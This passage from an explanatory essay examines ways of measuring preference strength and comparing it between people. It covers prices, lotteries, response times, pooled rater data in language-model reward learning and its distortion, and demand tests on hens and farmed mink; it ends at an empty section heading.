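Money is the most common measure, but using it assumes that each euro matters equally to the person. That is reasonable for pastries but not for an operation that would use up her savings. A higher price may also make her think that A is better quality, so the amount she is willing to pay would overstate how much she wanted it before. Her answer can also depend on whether she is buying or selling, as with the mug that a buyer values at $4 and its owner at $7. Some people won't put a price on certain things.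 A widow who refuses every offer for her wedding ring strongly prefers to keep it, but that doesn't mean she would give up her home to do so.

Time and effort can replace money as measures of preference for people who have little money, and for animals. If Ana will queue for up to 10 minutes for a pastry and up to 5 for a coffee, she seems to want the pastry twice as much. This assumes that the tenth minute is no worse for her than the first, which is wrong if she has a meeting in eight minutes. Effort has the same problem, because the second kilometre of a walk is usually harder than the first.

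Willingness to wait longer also reflects both how strongly a person prefers something and how patient they are. Suppose Ana would rather have a fresh pastry in three days than a stale one today. If each day of delay multiplies a pastry's value to her by 0.9, the fresh one must be worth at least about 1.4 times as much to her as the stale one, because 0.9³ is about 0.73. If the factor is 0.5, it must be worth at least 8 times as much. We therefore need to know how patient she is to infer how much she wants the fresh pastry from her willingness to wait.

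### Lotteries

The traveller who was indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff (otherwise Amsterdam) measured her preferences in probabilities instead of euros. But people don't weight outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1992 estimates imply that a typical person choosing between gains gives a 75% chance a weight of only about 57%. If the traveller does this, Bangkok belongs at about 0.57 on a scale from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1, not at 0.75. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is then only about 1.3 times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, instead of three times.

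In 1996, Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe proposed a method that avoids this problem by using the same probabilities in every question. Suppose we offer someone two gambles on a coin flip. The first pays 10 days of holiday for heads and 100 euros for tails. The second pays more holiday for heads and nothing for tails, and we increase the holiday until she is indifferent, say at 14 days. We then repeat the question with 14 days instead of 10 in the first gamble, and she is indifferent when the second pays 20. In both cases, the extra holiday for heads makes up for giving up 100 euros for tails. The 6 days from 14 to 20 are therefore worth as much to her as the 4 days from 10 to 14, however she weighs a 50% chance.

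Each answer determines the next question, so an early mistake affects all the later ones. The method also assumes that the value of the holiday doesn't depend on what she would have won for tails, and that she can answer carefully about hypothetical gambles.

### Rating scales

Asking people how strongly they prefer something is much easier, but the answers are hard to interpret as quantities. If Ana rates a pastry 9 out of 10, a roll 7 and porridge 5, we can say that she prefers the pastry to the roll as strongly as the roll to porridge only if each point on her scale represents the same difference in preference. If she then tastes a much better pastry, she can rate it only one point higher. People also use scales inconsistently, even within one session. In the PRISM-X experiment, participants' scores for the chatbots often disagreed with their own rankings. Two people may also use the same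 scale differently, which matters when we compare the strength of their preferences.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested whether a reward model learns better when it is also told how strongly people say they prefer an answer. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers and marked each preference as slight or clear. They trained the model to give larger score differences to comparisons that a worker had marked as clear. Its accuracy on a separate benchmark was 0.6 percentage points higher than with training on choices alone, a difference that could be due to chance. A finer scale might do better, because two labels carry little information and a label could help only if the same worker had given another comparison the other label.

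### How long people take to choose

People usually take longer to choose between options they value about equally. David Card and colleagues found that journal editors take longer over papers whose quality makes the decision close. Konovalov and Krajbich tested whether this pattern is strong enough to reveal preferences. Even among people who had all chosen the same option, response times helped predict their other choices. Response times also helped predict whether someone would reverse a decision when given the same choice again.

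The drift-diffusion model offers an explanation. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence about the two options until the total for one of them reaches a threshold. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the utility gap, v. If the thresholds are at +a and −a, and the noise has a standard size, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average time = a × tanh(av) / v

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The first formula is the softmax model with β = 2a, so someone who waits for more evidence chooses more consistently. The second formula shows how response times can separate strength from consistency.

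| Utility gap | β | Picks A | Average time, in the model's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 73% | 0.0023 |

To recover the gap in the first row, we subtract the share of B choices from the share of A choices and divide by the average time. This gives 0.46/0.23 = 2, which is the gap divided by the threshold. Half the log-odds of picking A is 0.5, which is the gap times the threshold. Multiplying the two gives the gap squared, 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the gap is 1. The same steps for the last row give a gap of 10.

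These results depend on the noise always being the same size. If the gap, the threshold and the noise all doubled, the person would make the same choices in the same times. Response times therefore measure strength relative to noise, and the noise may differ between a familiar choice and a confusing one.

The threshold can also change from one choice to the next. Ana may pick up her usual pastry in a second out of habit, but spend ten minutes comparing two flats, even though she much prefers one of them, because the decision is important. Comparing the two times would wrongly suggest that she cares more about the pastry. The recorded time also includes reading and moving, which can account for most of the total when someone compares two long texts.

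### What response times add to noisy choices

In 2021, Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed that response times can help us infer preferences from choices even if we don't know the shape of the noise. Suppose someone's preferences vary from day to day. On 60% of days she prefers A by 1 unit, and on the other 40% she prefers B by 3. She picks A more often, but B is better for her on average, by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units. Under the usual assumption that the noise is symmetric, we would wrongly infer that A is better for her on average.

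Her response times would be a warning sign, because she chooses B quickly and A slowly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' test compares how many times she has picked each option within one second, two seconds and every other time limit. If A is ahead at every limit, it has the higher average utility, whatever the distribution of the noise. Here B is ahead at the short limits, so the test doesn't show that she prefers A. The test works for any formula relating her speed to the gap in utility, as long as she chooses faster on days when the gap is larger.

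Developers who train language models on pooled ratings face the same problem if 60% of raters slightly prefer one answer and 40% strongly prefer the other. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use response times to estimate the average gap, even if every rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. They tested the method on simulated data and on real choices between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later. It did as well as a version given the threshold in advance, while the error of a method using only choices stopped shrinking as the data grew. Their main result assumes that all raters have the same threshold, so a rater who decides quickly out of carelessness would count as having strong preferences.

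Response times are most useful where choices are nearly unanimous. With a threshold of 1, widening the gap between two options from 3 to 6 raises the chance that someone picks the better one only from 99.8% to almost 100%, but it halves their average time from 0.33 to 0.17. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that when rewards are a weighted sum of known features, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if only choices are used, and much more slowly if response times are added. They also found lower errors with response times in experiments on preferences between images. But they generated both the choices and the times from the drift-diffusion model, so the experiments show what response times could add if people behaved as the model predicts.

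Kaufmann and colleagues' method requires fewer assumptions. It ranks each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger gaps in reward for the faster ones. It doesn't matter that some people read slowly, because the method compares each rater's times only with one another. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match a model trained on choices alone.

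When they tried it on the real response times in MultiPref, the times did not help. Workers had also rated each answer on several qualities and explained their preferences, so the recorded times probably included much more than the time spent choosing. It was more useful to treat a preference as stronger when more of the four people who judged each pair agreed, which raised benchmark accuracy by 3 percentage points. But agreement measures how many people share a preference, and four people who all slightly prefer the same answer would agree completely.

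### How much each value counts

Most options differ in several ways, so a helper needs to know how much each difference matters to the person. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) split this problem into two steps. They first use comparisons, such as how much more comfortable one route is than another, to learn what counts as serving each value. They then use inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights on these values that best explain an individual's choices.

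In their example, a driver cares about efficiency and sustainability. A short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, because of the fuel cars burn in traffic. A motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency has a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4. So the driver takes the motorway, although efficiency matters more to her and the city route is more efficient.

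We can also infer the relative weights she gives efficiency and sustainability from her choice. The city route is better by 0.3 for efficiency and worse by 0.8 for sustainability, so the two routes are equally good if efficiency has 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times the weight of sustainability. If she takes the motorway and doesn't make mistakes, the ratio must be below 2.7. Her choices between other pairs of routes would narrow the range further. The ratio depends on the units of the two scores, so "twice as important" has no meaning until those units are fixed.

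Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents. In a firefighting task with two values, it recovered the weights almost exactly, for example estimating 0.4 and 0.6 as 0.401 and 0.601. In the other task, agents chose routes through a network based on Shanghai's roads according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced their routes perfectly but sometimes got the weights wrong.

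| Value | True weight of one agent | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | 0 | 0.148 |
| Comfort | 0.33 | 0.405 |
| Efficiency | 0.67 | 0.447 |

The errors arose because faster roads in this network also tended to use less fuel. An agent that cared only about time and comfort therefore behaved like one that also cared about fuel. The mistake has an effect only when time and fuel conflict. An assistant using the learned weights would then accept one extra unit of travel time to save a little over three units of fuel, although this agent would give up no time to save fuel.

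The test was also easier than learning from people would be. The researchers gave the algorithm each agent's complete decision rule, rather than a sample of trips from which to infer the weights. They also assumed that everyone agrees on what serves each value, although Ana may mistake a sugary muffin for a healthy one.

### Choosing the next question

A learner that can ask questions can choose informative ones instead of waiting for informative choices to arise. Suppose the driver's efficiency weight is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4 times her sustainability weight, and she never makes mistakes. If the learner asks her to choose between the two routes above, she will take the motorway if the ratio is 1 or 2 and the city route if it is 3 or 4. If she picks the motorway, the learner should next ask about two routes that she would value equally if the ratio were 1.5. Two questions are then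 enough to find the ratio. A choice between two routes would reveal nothing if one were worse in both respects, because she would reject that route at all four ratios.

If the driver sometimes makes mistakes, the learner can choose the question with the highest expected information:

expected information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

Here H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The first term is high if the learner can't predict the driver's answer, and the second is low if someone who knew her weights could predict it. A good question is therefore one that the driver finds easy but whose answer the learner can't predict.

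With β = 1, asking the driver to choose between the two routes would reveal little about the ratio. The city route is better by only 0.1 if the ratio is 3 and worse by 0.2 if it is 2, so she would be almost guessing. The expected information is 0.02 bits, where 1 bit halves a list of equally likely possibilities. If the question covers ten such trips and she is just as consistent, both differences are ten times as large and the expected information rises to about 0.6 bits. Villin and colleagues apply a similar principle when they choose the environment in which to watch an expert.

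Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the same formula for robots that a person has already partly taught. In one example, a person shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee past a laptop but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to people. A standard learner would treat this as evidence that she hardly cares about the distance to people, and would waste questions correcting the error. Merker and colleagues' robot detects which features she neglected and discards its inferences about those features. It then asks her to choose between movements that differ mainly in those features. In simulations, this improved the robot's performance by 13% on average after five questions, and by 31% after four questions in the most favourable case.

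The researchers also tried telling people which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 participants, this made the questions easier to answer and helped the robot learn. The researchers had given the participants objectives to follow, so the study tested how well people can convey preferences, not whether they know their own. In some of the simulations, the same instruction helped at first but later reduced performance. Someone who compares two movements only by their distance from people can show that she wants more distance, but not how much closer to the laptop she would let the mug go to get it. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the feature over the others.

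## Can the strength of preferences be compared between people?

Suppose Makena prefers meat to fish, Laurence prefers fish to meat, and they have to share one dish. We could ask each of them about prices or lotteries to find out how strong that preference is compared with their other preferences. To order the dish that matters more, we would also need to know whether Makena's preference is stronger than Laurence's.

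Their choices don't contain this information. As with the travellers' lotteries, multiplying all of Makena's utilities by ten would change none of her choices. (In the softmax model, we would also have to divide her β by ten.) But her preference would then count ten times as much in a sum of the two diners' utilities. Greaves and Lederman (2016) introduce these two diners in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*. They point out that each person's preferences form a separate ranking and that nothing obvious connects one ranking to another.

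People compare well-being between individuals all the time. Greaves and Lederman say that they are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome was, which compares levels of well-being. They also say that someone who gives $5 towards a mosquito net loses much less than a child gains from protection against malaria, which compares differences in well-being. Doing the most good in total requires comparing differences, while giving priority to the worst off requires comparing levels.

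### Robbins's objection and the replies

In 1932, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could establish that one person gets more satisfaction from something than another does. We can observe what both people buy and say, but we can't look into their minds and compare. Robbins didn't object to people making such comparisons, but he thought they were value judgements, which economists shouldn't present as science. In 1938, he retold a story about a Brahmin who rejected utilitarianism because he was sure he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disagreed with the Brahmin but didn't think scientific methods could settle the matter.

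This argument may also imply that we can't know whether other people feel anything, since we can't look into their minds to check. Yet we don't doubt that a man with a badly burnt hand is in pain. We infer it from his injury, his behaviour and his similarity to us, and the same evidence suggests that his pain is worse than our annoyance at a late bus. In 1950, Ian Little argued that everyday comparisons like this are ordinary claims of fact. That seems right for large differences, but it doesn't settle whether Makena cares more about meat than Laurence does about fish.

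Other economists tried to avoid comparing the strength of people's preferences. They counted a change as an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose. If Makena would pay up to 20 euros to have meat and Laurence up to 5 to have fish, then by this test they should order meat. Greaves and Lederman object that the test still involves a comparison, because it treats a unit of money as equally important to everyone. If Makena is rich and Laurence is poor, his 5 euros may reflect a stronger preference than her 20.

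Refusing all comparisons also creates a problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule based only on people's separate rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Echenique and colleagues cite a 1977 paper in which Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers trace this result to the assumption that nobody's utilities can be compared with anyone else's. If we can compare utilities, we can add them up to make a collective choice.

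Sevilla (2009), in the unpublished draft *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, seeks a common measure in the brain. If a given way of valuing one's life always occurs with the same type of brain state, we could compare people's brain states. Sevilla leaves open whether any single attitude of this kind sums up how well a life is going. The idea seems more promising for pleasure and pain than for considered judgements. For example, two parents may both calmly judge that their children matter more than anything else, and it is unclear what a brain scan could measure to show whose judgement is stronger.

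### Imagining being someone else

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi proposed a solution that extends the imagined-perspective method. An observer imagines being Makena, with Makena's tastes as well as her dinner, and then being Laurence, with his tastes and his dinner. Each of them could be eating meat or fish, so there are four possibilities, and the observer ranks them by which she would rather be in. Philosophers call this ranking her extended preferences. She then chooses between lotteries over the four possibilities, which gives her a utility scale like the traveller's.

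Suppose she puts being Makena with meat at 1 and being Laurence with meat at 0, as the best and worst possibilities. She is indifferent between being Makena with fish and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best possibility and a 20% chance of the worst, so being Makena with fish goes at 0.8. Being Laurence with fish goes at 0.4, because she is indifferent between that and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best. If they order fish instead of meat, Makena loses 0.2 and Laurence gains 0.4, so they should order fish. The numbers have a common unit because they all come from one person's ranking.

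Harsanyi also proved a theorem about adding up utilities, summarised in *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training language models. Suppose that each person's preferences between lotteries, and society's, meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. If society is also indifferent whenever every individual is, and treats people symmetrically, it must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine which unit to use for each person's utility, so we still need an observer.

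Another observer may know just as much and disagree. If he puts being Laurence with fish at 0.1 and agrees about everything else, then by his numbers Laurence gains less from fish than Makena loses, and they should order meat. Harsanyi expected such disagreements to disappear with enough knowledge. He reasoned that people's tastes differ because of their biology and upbringing, so observers who also imagined having another person's biology and upbringing would all be relying on the same laws of human psychology. John Broome objected in 1993 that knowing what causes a preference is different from having it. Someone who loves quiet may understand exactly why a rock musician enjoys her life and still prefer to be a librarian. Greaves and Lederman also deny that all rational and fully informed people would have the same extended preferences, at least in the usual, fairly undemanding sense of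 "rational".

Greaves and Lederman argue that every version of Harsanyi's approach has a serious problem. It may conflict with people's preferences about their own lives, for example if the observer would rather be Makena with fish although Makena prefers meat. It may leave a huge number of comparisons unsettled, which could happen if we accepted only the rankings that all observers share. If it avoids both problems, it needs a deeply unattractive account of how preferences make one life better than another.

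The philosopher Matthew Adler, who has used extended preferences in his own work, raised a puzzle about what they are. Makena can't be Laurence, so if she prefers being herself with meat to being him with fish, she seems to be ranking something impossible. Greaves and Lederman find this less troubling than Adler. It makes sense to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. He can't act on this preference, but neither can a sick person act on a preference for being well if there is no cure. This reply assumes that a preference can be something other than a choice, so anyone who follows Samuelson can't use it.

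Even if extended preferences make sense, an observer can get the facts about other people's lives wrong. Sevilla objects that the method assumes perfect sympathy, when the original problem was that we don't know what other people's lives are like for them. People often misjudge even their partners' opinions, so imagining a stranger's whole life accurately would be hard.

### Giving everyone the same scale

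Another approach is to rescale everyone's utilities by a fixed rule. The equal-range rule, or zero-one rule, sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. The equal-variance rule gives everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average.

The two rules can pick different winners. For example, 21 colleagues are choosing one restaurant for lunch. Ten of them like the curry house best and the pizzeria least, and the noodle bar falls exactly halfway between. The other eleven like the pizzeria best and find the other two equally bad.

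| Restaurant | Total under equal range | Total under equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| Curry house | 10 | 24.5 |
| Noodle bar | 5 | 12.2 |
| Pizzeria | 11 | 23.3 |

Under equal range, each curry lover adds 1 point to the curry house and each pizza lover adds 1 point to the pizzeria, so the pizzeria wins. To equalise the variances, we divide each person's numbers by the standard deviation of those numbers (the square root of the variance), which is 0.41 for the curry lovers and 0.47 for the pizza lovers. A curry lover now adds 2.45 points to the curry house, but a pizza lover adds only 2.12 to the pizzeria, so the curry house wins.

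The result can also depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose someone suggests a burger bar, which the curry lovers like as little as the pizzeria. The pizza lovers place it twice as far below the pizzeria as they place the curry house. Under equal range, the burger bar now scores 0 for the pizza lovers, so their scores for the curry house and the noodle bar rise to 0.5. The curry house's total rises to 15.5 and beats the pizzeria's 11, although nobody has changed their mind about curry or pizza.

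Both rules erase real differences in intensity. Two travellers with the same ranking and the same indifference point get the same numbers under either rule, even if one cares far more about where she goes. Sevilla describes John, who is depressed even when he has his most preferred option, while someone else is happy with hers. The equal-range rule counts them as equally well off. Its defenders can't reply that nobody would be depressed with their most preferred option, because they adopted the rule to avoid making claims about people's minds.

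The rules are easier to defend as ways of sharing influence. Giving each person one vote doesn't imply that everyone cares equally about the election. A developer who gives all users' preferences the same range can likewise claim to treat users equally, but not to have measured how much each cares.

### What pooled choices add up to

Developers who train a language model on many people's ratings also combine preferences, often without stating the rule they use. Suppose 60 people prefer answer X by 1 unit and 40 prefer answer Y by 3 units, and assume that a unit is the same for everyone. Adding up the strengths favours Y by 120 to 60. But if everyone chooses without error, X wins 60% of comparisons, and a reward model trained on those comparisons gives X the higher score.

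If all 100 people instead follow the softmax model with β = 1, those who prefer X pick it 73% of the time, and those who prefer Y pick X only 5% of the time. X wins 0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.047, or about 46% of comparisons, so Y gets the higher score. Noise helps Y because the people who prefer X have weaker preferences and go against them more often, so their choices partly cancel out. Once β rises above about 1.6, X is ahead again. If the aim is to satisfy the stronger preferences, more careful raters can therefore make the pooled result worse.

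This calculation gives everyone the same β. If the 40 people who prefer Y are careless, with a β of 0.1, they pick X 43% of the time despite their strong preference, and X wins 61% of comparisons. We can't tell from choices alone whether someone chooses carefully or has strong preferences, so assuming a common β is already a way of comparing people. It means measuring each person's preferences relative to the noise in their choices and treating that noise as the same size for everyone. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that their response-time method makes an equivalent assumption by giving all raters the same decision threshold.

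Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give an example of how pooling ratings could do harm. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' ratings. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This spares the majority a small inconvenience, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college. The researchers call a rater's income "hidden context" because it affects the ratings but the reward model doesn't receive it as input.

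A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons that it wins against the other answers. The proof assumes that the model can give every answer any score and that developers compare all pairs equally often.

Under this rule, the choice between X and Y can depend on what else is in the data. Suppose nobody makes errors and the developers add Z, a slightly worse copy of Y that everyone ranks just below it. Y wins 40% of comparisons with X and 100% with Z, an average of 70%. X wins 60% against each of the others, so Y overtakes it. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that language models naturally produce many near-copies of the same answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight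 to answers with many close neighbours. They also report that many developers record only which answer in each pair the majority preferred, which discards the difference between a 60% majority and a 99% one.

### Why more data doesn't reveal the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons can't, in general, show which answer has the highest average utility. Halpern and colleagues explain that this is true even when there are only two answers and the softmax formula is known. In the sixty-forty population with β = 1, X wins 46% of comparisons, and the average preference favours Y by 0.6 units. In another population, 10 people prefer X by 10 units and 90 prefer Y by 0.42. X again wins 46%, but the average favours X by about 0.6. Developers can't work out which population they have from one anonymous comparison per rater, however many raters they hire.

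Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling does rank answers by their average utility if people's differences from the average follow the same pattern for every answer, except for some unusual patterns. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because opinions about the grant are much more divided than opinions about, say, a clear layout.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also suggest training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on a dataset in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Using the low end of each answer's predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method can detect disagreement and make a system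 more cautious about it, but it doesn't show which side has the stronger preferences.

### When everyone agrees

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested reward learning against the requirement that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher score. Checking this doesn't require comparing how strong different raters' preferences are. A model that ranks answers by their Borda count meets the requirement. But they prove that the usual ways of fitting a reward model can violate it if the model has to score answers by a weighted sum of their features. Such models can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking, even when the majority preferences between pairs of answers form a consistent ranking.

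Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show how this could happen even with a single rater. Suppose a reward model can use only detail and warmth, the total size of its weights is limited, and the rater cares ten times as much about warmth as about detail. Answer A has 1 unit more detail than B and the same warmth. Answer C has 0.01 units less detail than B and 0.01 more warmth, so the rater prefers C to B. But A differs so much from B and C in detail that the model fits the data best by putting nearly all its weight on detail. It then scores B above C, the reverse of the rater's preference.

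With several raters, disagreement can act like such a limit, because large weights make the model confidently wrong about some of them. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can persist in more flexible models, including small neural networks. They also show that it disappears for weighted sums under idealised conditions where comparisons cover all combinations of features evenly. This suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing more carefully which answers to compare. Ge and colleagues instead designed a voting rule that meets both requirements, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates them less often than the standard weighted-sum model. The proofs of failure use specially constructed cases, so they don't show how often commercial reward models contradict unanimous raters.

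### How far the result can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility pooling can lose. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. With a distortion of 2, people could end up with half of what was possible. Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and give everyone the same β, so they assume a common scale from the start. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

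(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

Suppose β = 5 and there are 1,000 people. About 25 of them value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 975 value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The 25 almost always pick A, the 975 pick it slightly less than half the time, and overall A wins 50% of its comparisons with each other answer. The other answers also tie with one another. No method can identify A from this data except by luck, even though A's average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other answer.

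| β | How often someone picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for standard reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 5.0 | 25 |

The last column assumes that the trained model may give any answer. For large β, the worst-case distortion of standard reward learning is at least about β, twice the lowest that any method can guarantee. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original one, and the distortion of standard reward learning can then grow exponentially with β. The reward model may score two answers mainly by how they compare with a third answer that is common in the data, even if the trained model will almost never give it. For some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, the distortion has no upper limit.

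Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the lowest possible distortion in the table, even when the trained model has to stay close to the original. It finds a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, instead of scoring answers. But it can't recover information missing from the comparisons. If the sixty and the forty choose without error, NLHF also picks X, because X wins 60% of the time.

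All these bounds describe worst cases, and results in real populations may be much better. But the bounds show that a large, accurate dataset of comparisons doesn't guarantee a good result on average.

### Asking twice, or giving people different answers

Asking each rater more than one question can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, while one is not. If everyone in the two populations where X wins 46% of comparisons compared X and Y twice, without remembering the first answer, people would repeat their choice 73% of the time in the sixty-forty population and 57% of the time in the other. These figures again assume a common β, since someone may repeat her choice because she answers carefully rather than because she has a strong preference.

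A system that can tell which users prefer X and which prefer Y can sometimes avoid comparing the strength of their preferences, because it can give each user the answer they prefer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that applies this idea to groups of users, which may overlap. With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that NLHF gives only to the population as a whole, and groups whose members share a favourite can do better.

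The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. In the group that did worst, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. They calculated distortion by treating the ratings as utilities, which assumes that a point on the scale means the same to every taster. Giving people different answers works for coffee and for many questions to a chatbot, but not when people have to share one option, as Makena and Laurence do with their dish.

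## What can be learned about what animals want, and how much?

A hen can't tell researchers what she prefers, so they often start with a choice test. They connect two enclosures, let the hen move freely between them, and record which one she enters or how long she stays in each.

Dawkins (1977), in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, found that hens showed no clear preference between a battery cage and a larger indoor pen with wood shavings on the floor. This surprised her, and she suggested that the cage and pen may not have seemed different enough to the hens. When the alternative was an outdoor run, hens that had been living outside strongly preferred it to a cage. Hens from battery cages also preferred the run, but only once they had got used to it, so on their first day they might have seemed to like cages.

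Novelty can have the opposite effect, when an animal eagerly explores a new object but ignores it a day later. Animals may also choose what is attractive now over what is better for them later, as Ana does at the bakery. A choice test only ranks the options on offer. A hen that picks the better of two bad cages may still be badly off, and her choice doesn't show how much the difference matters to her.

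### Raising the price

In 1983, Marian Dawkins proposed measuring how much animals want something with an idea from economics. When prices rise, people keep buying bread but cut back on luxuries. In a consumer-demand test, a researcher trains an animal to work for access to a resource, such as by pushing a weighted door. The researcher then makes the door heavier in steps and plots the number of visits at each weight.

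Suppose a mink visits a pool 20 times a day when the door weighs 0.25 kg and 16 times when it weighs 1 kg. Its visits to a plastic tunnel fall from 20 to 5. Researchers have four common ways to turn such figures into a measure of strength:

- Elasticity is the slope of the line when both visits and price are on logarithmic scales. It is log(16/20) / log(1/0.25), or about −0.16, for the pool and −1 for the tunnel. The closer it is to zero, the less the animal cuts back as the price rises.
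- The reservation price is the highest price the animal will pay at all.
- Total expenditure is visits multiplied by price. With the 1 kg door, it is 16 for the pool and 5 for the tunnel.
- Consumer surplus is what the animal would have paid minus what it did pay. If a mink would push 3 kg for its first visit of the day, 2 kg for its second and 1 kg for its third, a 1 kg door costs it 3 for visits worth 6 to it, a surplus of 3.

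Dawkins first tried the approach on hens, which had to choose between food and litter in which they could scratch and dust-bathe. In one experiment she varied how long the hens had gone without food, and in a second she varied how much time they had to divide between the two. She found no evidence that hens treated litter as a necessity, but considered the results preliminary.

*Operant animal welfare* (Patterson-Kane, Pittman and Pajor, 2008) reviewed later experiments of this kind. Hens generally did little work for litter unless they could see it while they worked, but they worked as hard for a nest box as for food after 20 hours without eating. This comparison is much more informative than a free choice between cages with and without a nest box, because it measures the nest box against something we know is important to the hen.

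The review also shows how much the results depend on the test. Fully feathered hens would not peck a key for heat even at −5°C, and changed their behaviour to keep warm instead. Hens without their feathers did work for heat. Sheep that could operate a light switch kept the light on 82% of the time, but got far less light when each response turned it on for only a short period. They may have wanted light just as much in both tests but found the second too much trouble.

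### How much do mink want to swim?

*Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, 2001) reports the best-known demand test. Wild mink hunt in water, but farmed mink live in wire cages less than a metre long. The researchers gave each of 16 farm-raised mink an ordinary cage connected by doors to seven compartments. Six held a pool, a raised platform, new objects every day, a second nest site, toys or a tunnel, and the seventh was empty. The doors had no added weight at first, and the researchers then added weight in steps up to 1.25 kg, with seven days at each step.

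The pool came first on all four measures. The researchers then blocked the way to one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a hormone linked to stress, in the urine of 14 of the mink. Cortisol rose by 50% when they blocked the food and by 34% when they blocked the pool, but didn't rise when they blocked the second nest site or the empty compartment.

Mason and colleagues describe the mink's responses to losing food and losing the pool as indistinguishable. However, their manuscript gives a test statistic of 2.47 for this comparison, which would normally be significant with 14 animals, so either the number or the conclusion is probably wrong. Cortisol rose most in the mink that became most active without the pool, so exercise may have caused part of the rise.

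Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, who included a member of the original team, reviewed the evidence in *To swim or not to swim* (2008) and doubted that mink have an inborn need to swim. In one study, 14 of 40 mink with a water bath never entered it. In another, mink pressed a lever for swimming water and for a running wheel, and their demand for both was equally elastic. Stereotypies, the repetitive movements that often develop in barren cages, were not consistently more common in mink that had never had a pool than in mink that had one. In a later experiment, mink scrabbled at the blocked entrance to a bath but had no significant rise in stress hormones.

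Vinke and colleagues suggest that experience of swimming may create the desire to swim. Blocking a familiar door might also be stressful whatever is behind it, but that doesn't explain why blocking the nest site or the empty compartment had no such effect in the 2001 experiment. Kornum, Röcklinsberg and Gjerris (2017) report in *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science* that demand tests consistently show that mink value swimming water highly, while other studies indicate the opposite.

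These findings can all be true. A mink may not miss a pool it has never seen, yet may want one badly once it knows about pools. A farmer could then avoid frustrating her mink by never showing them a pool, but they might still enjoy one. Young mink with water to swim in play more, which people usually take as a good sign.

### Which measure shows strength?

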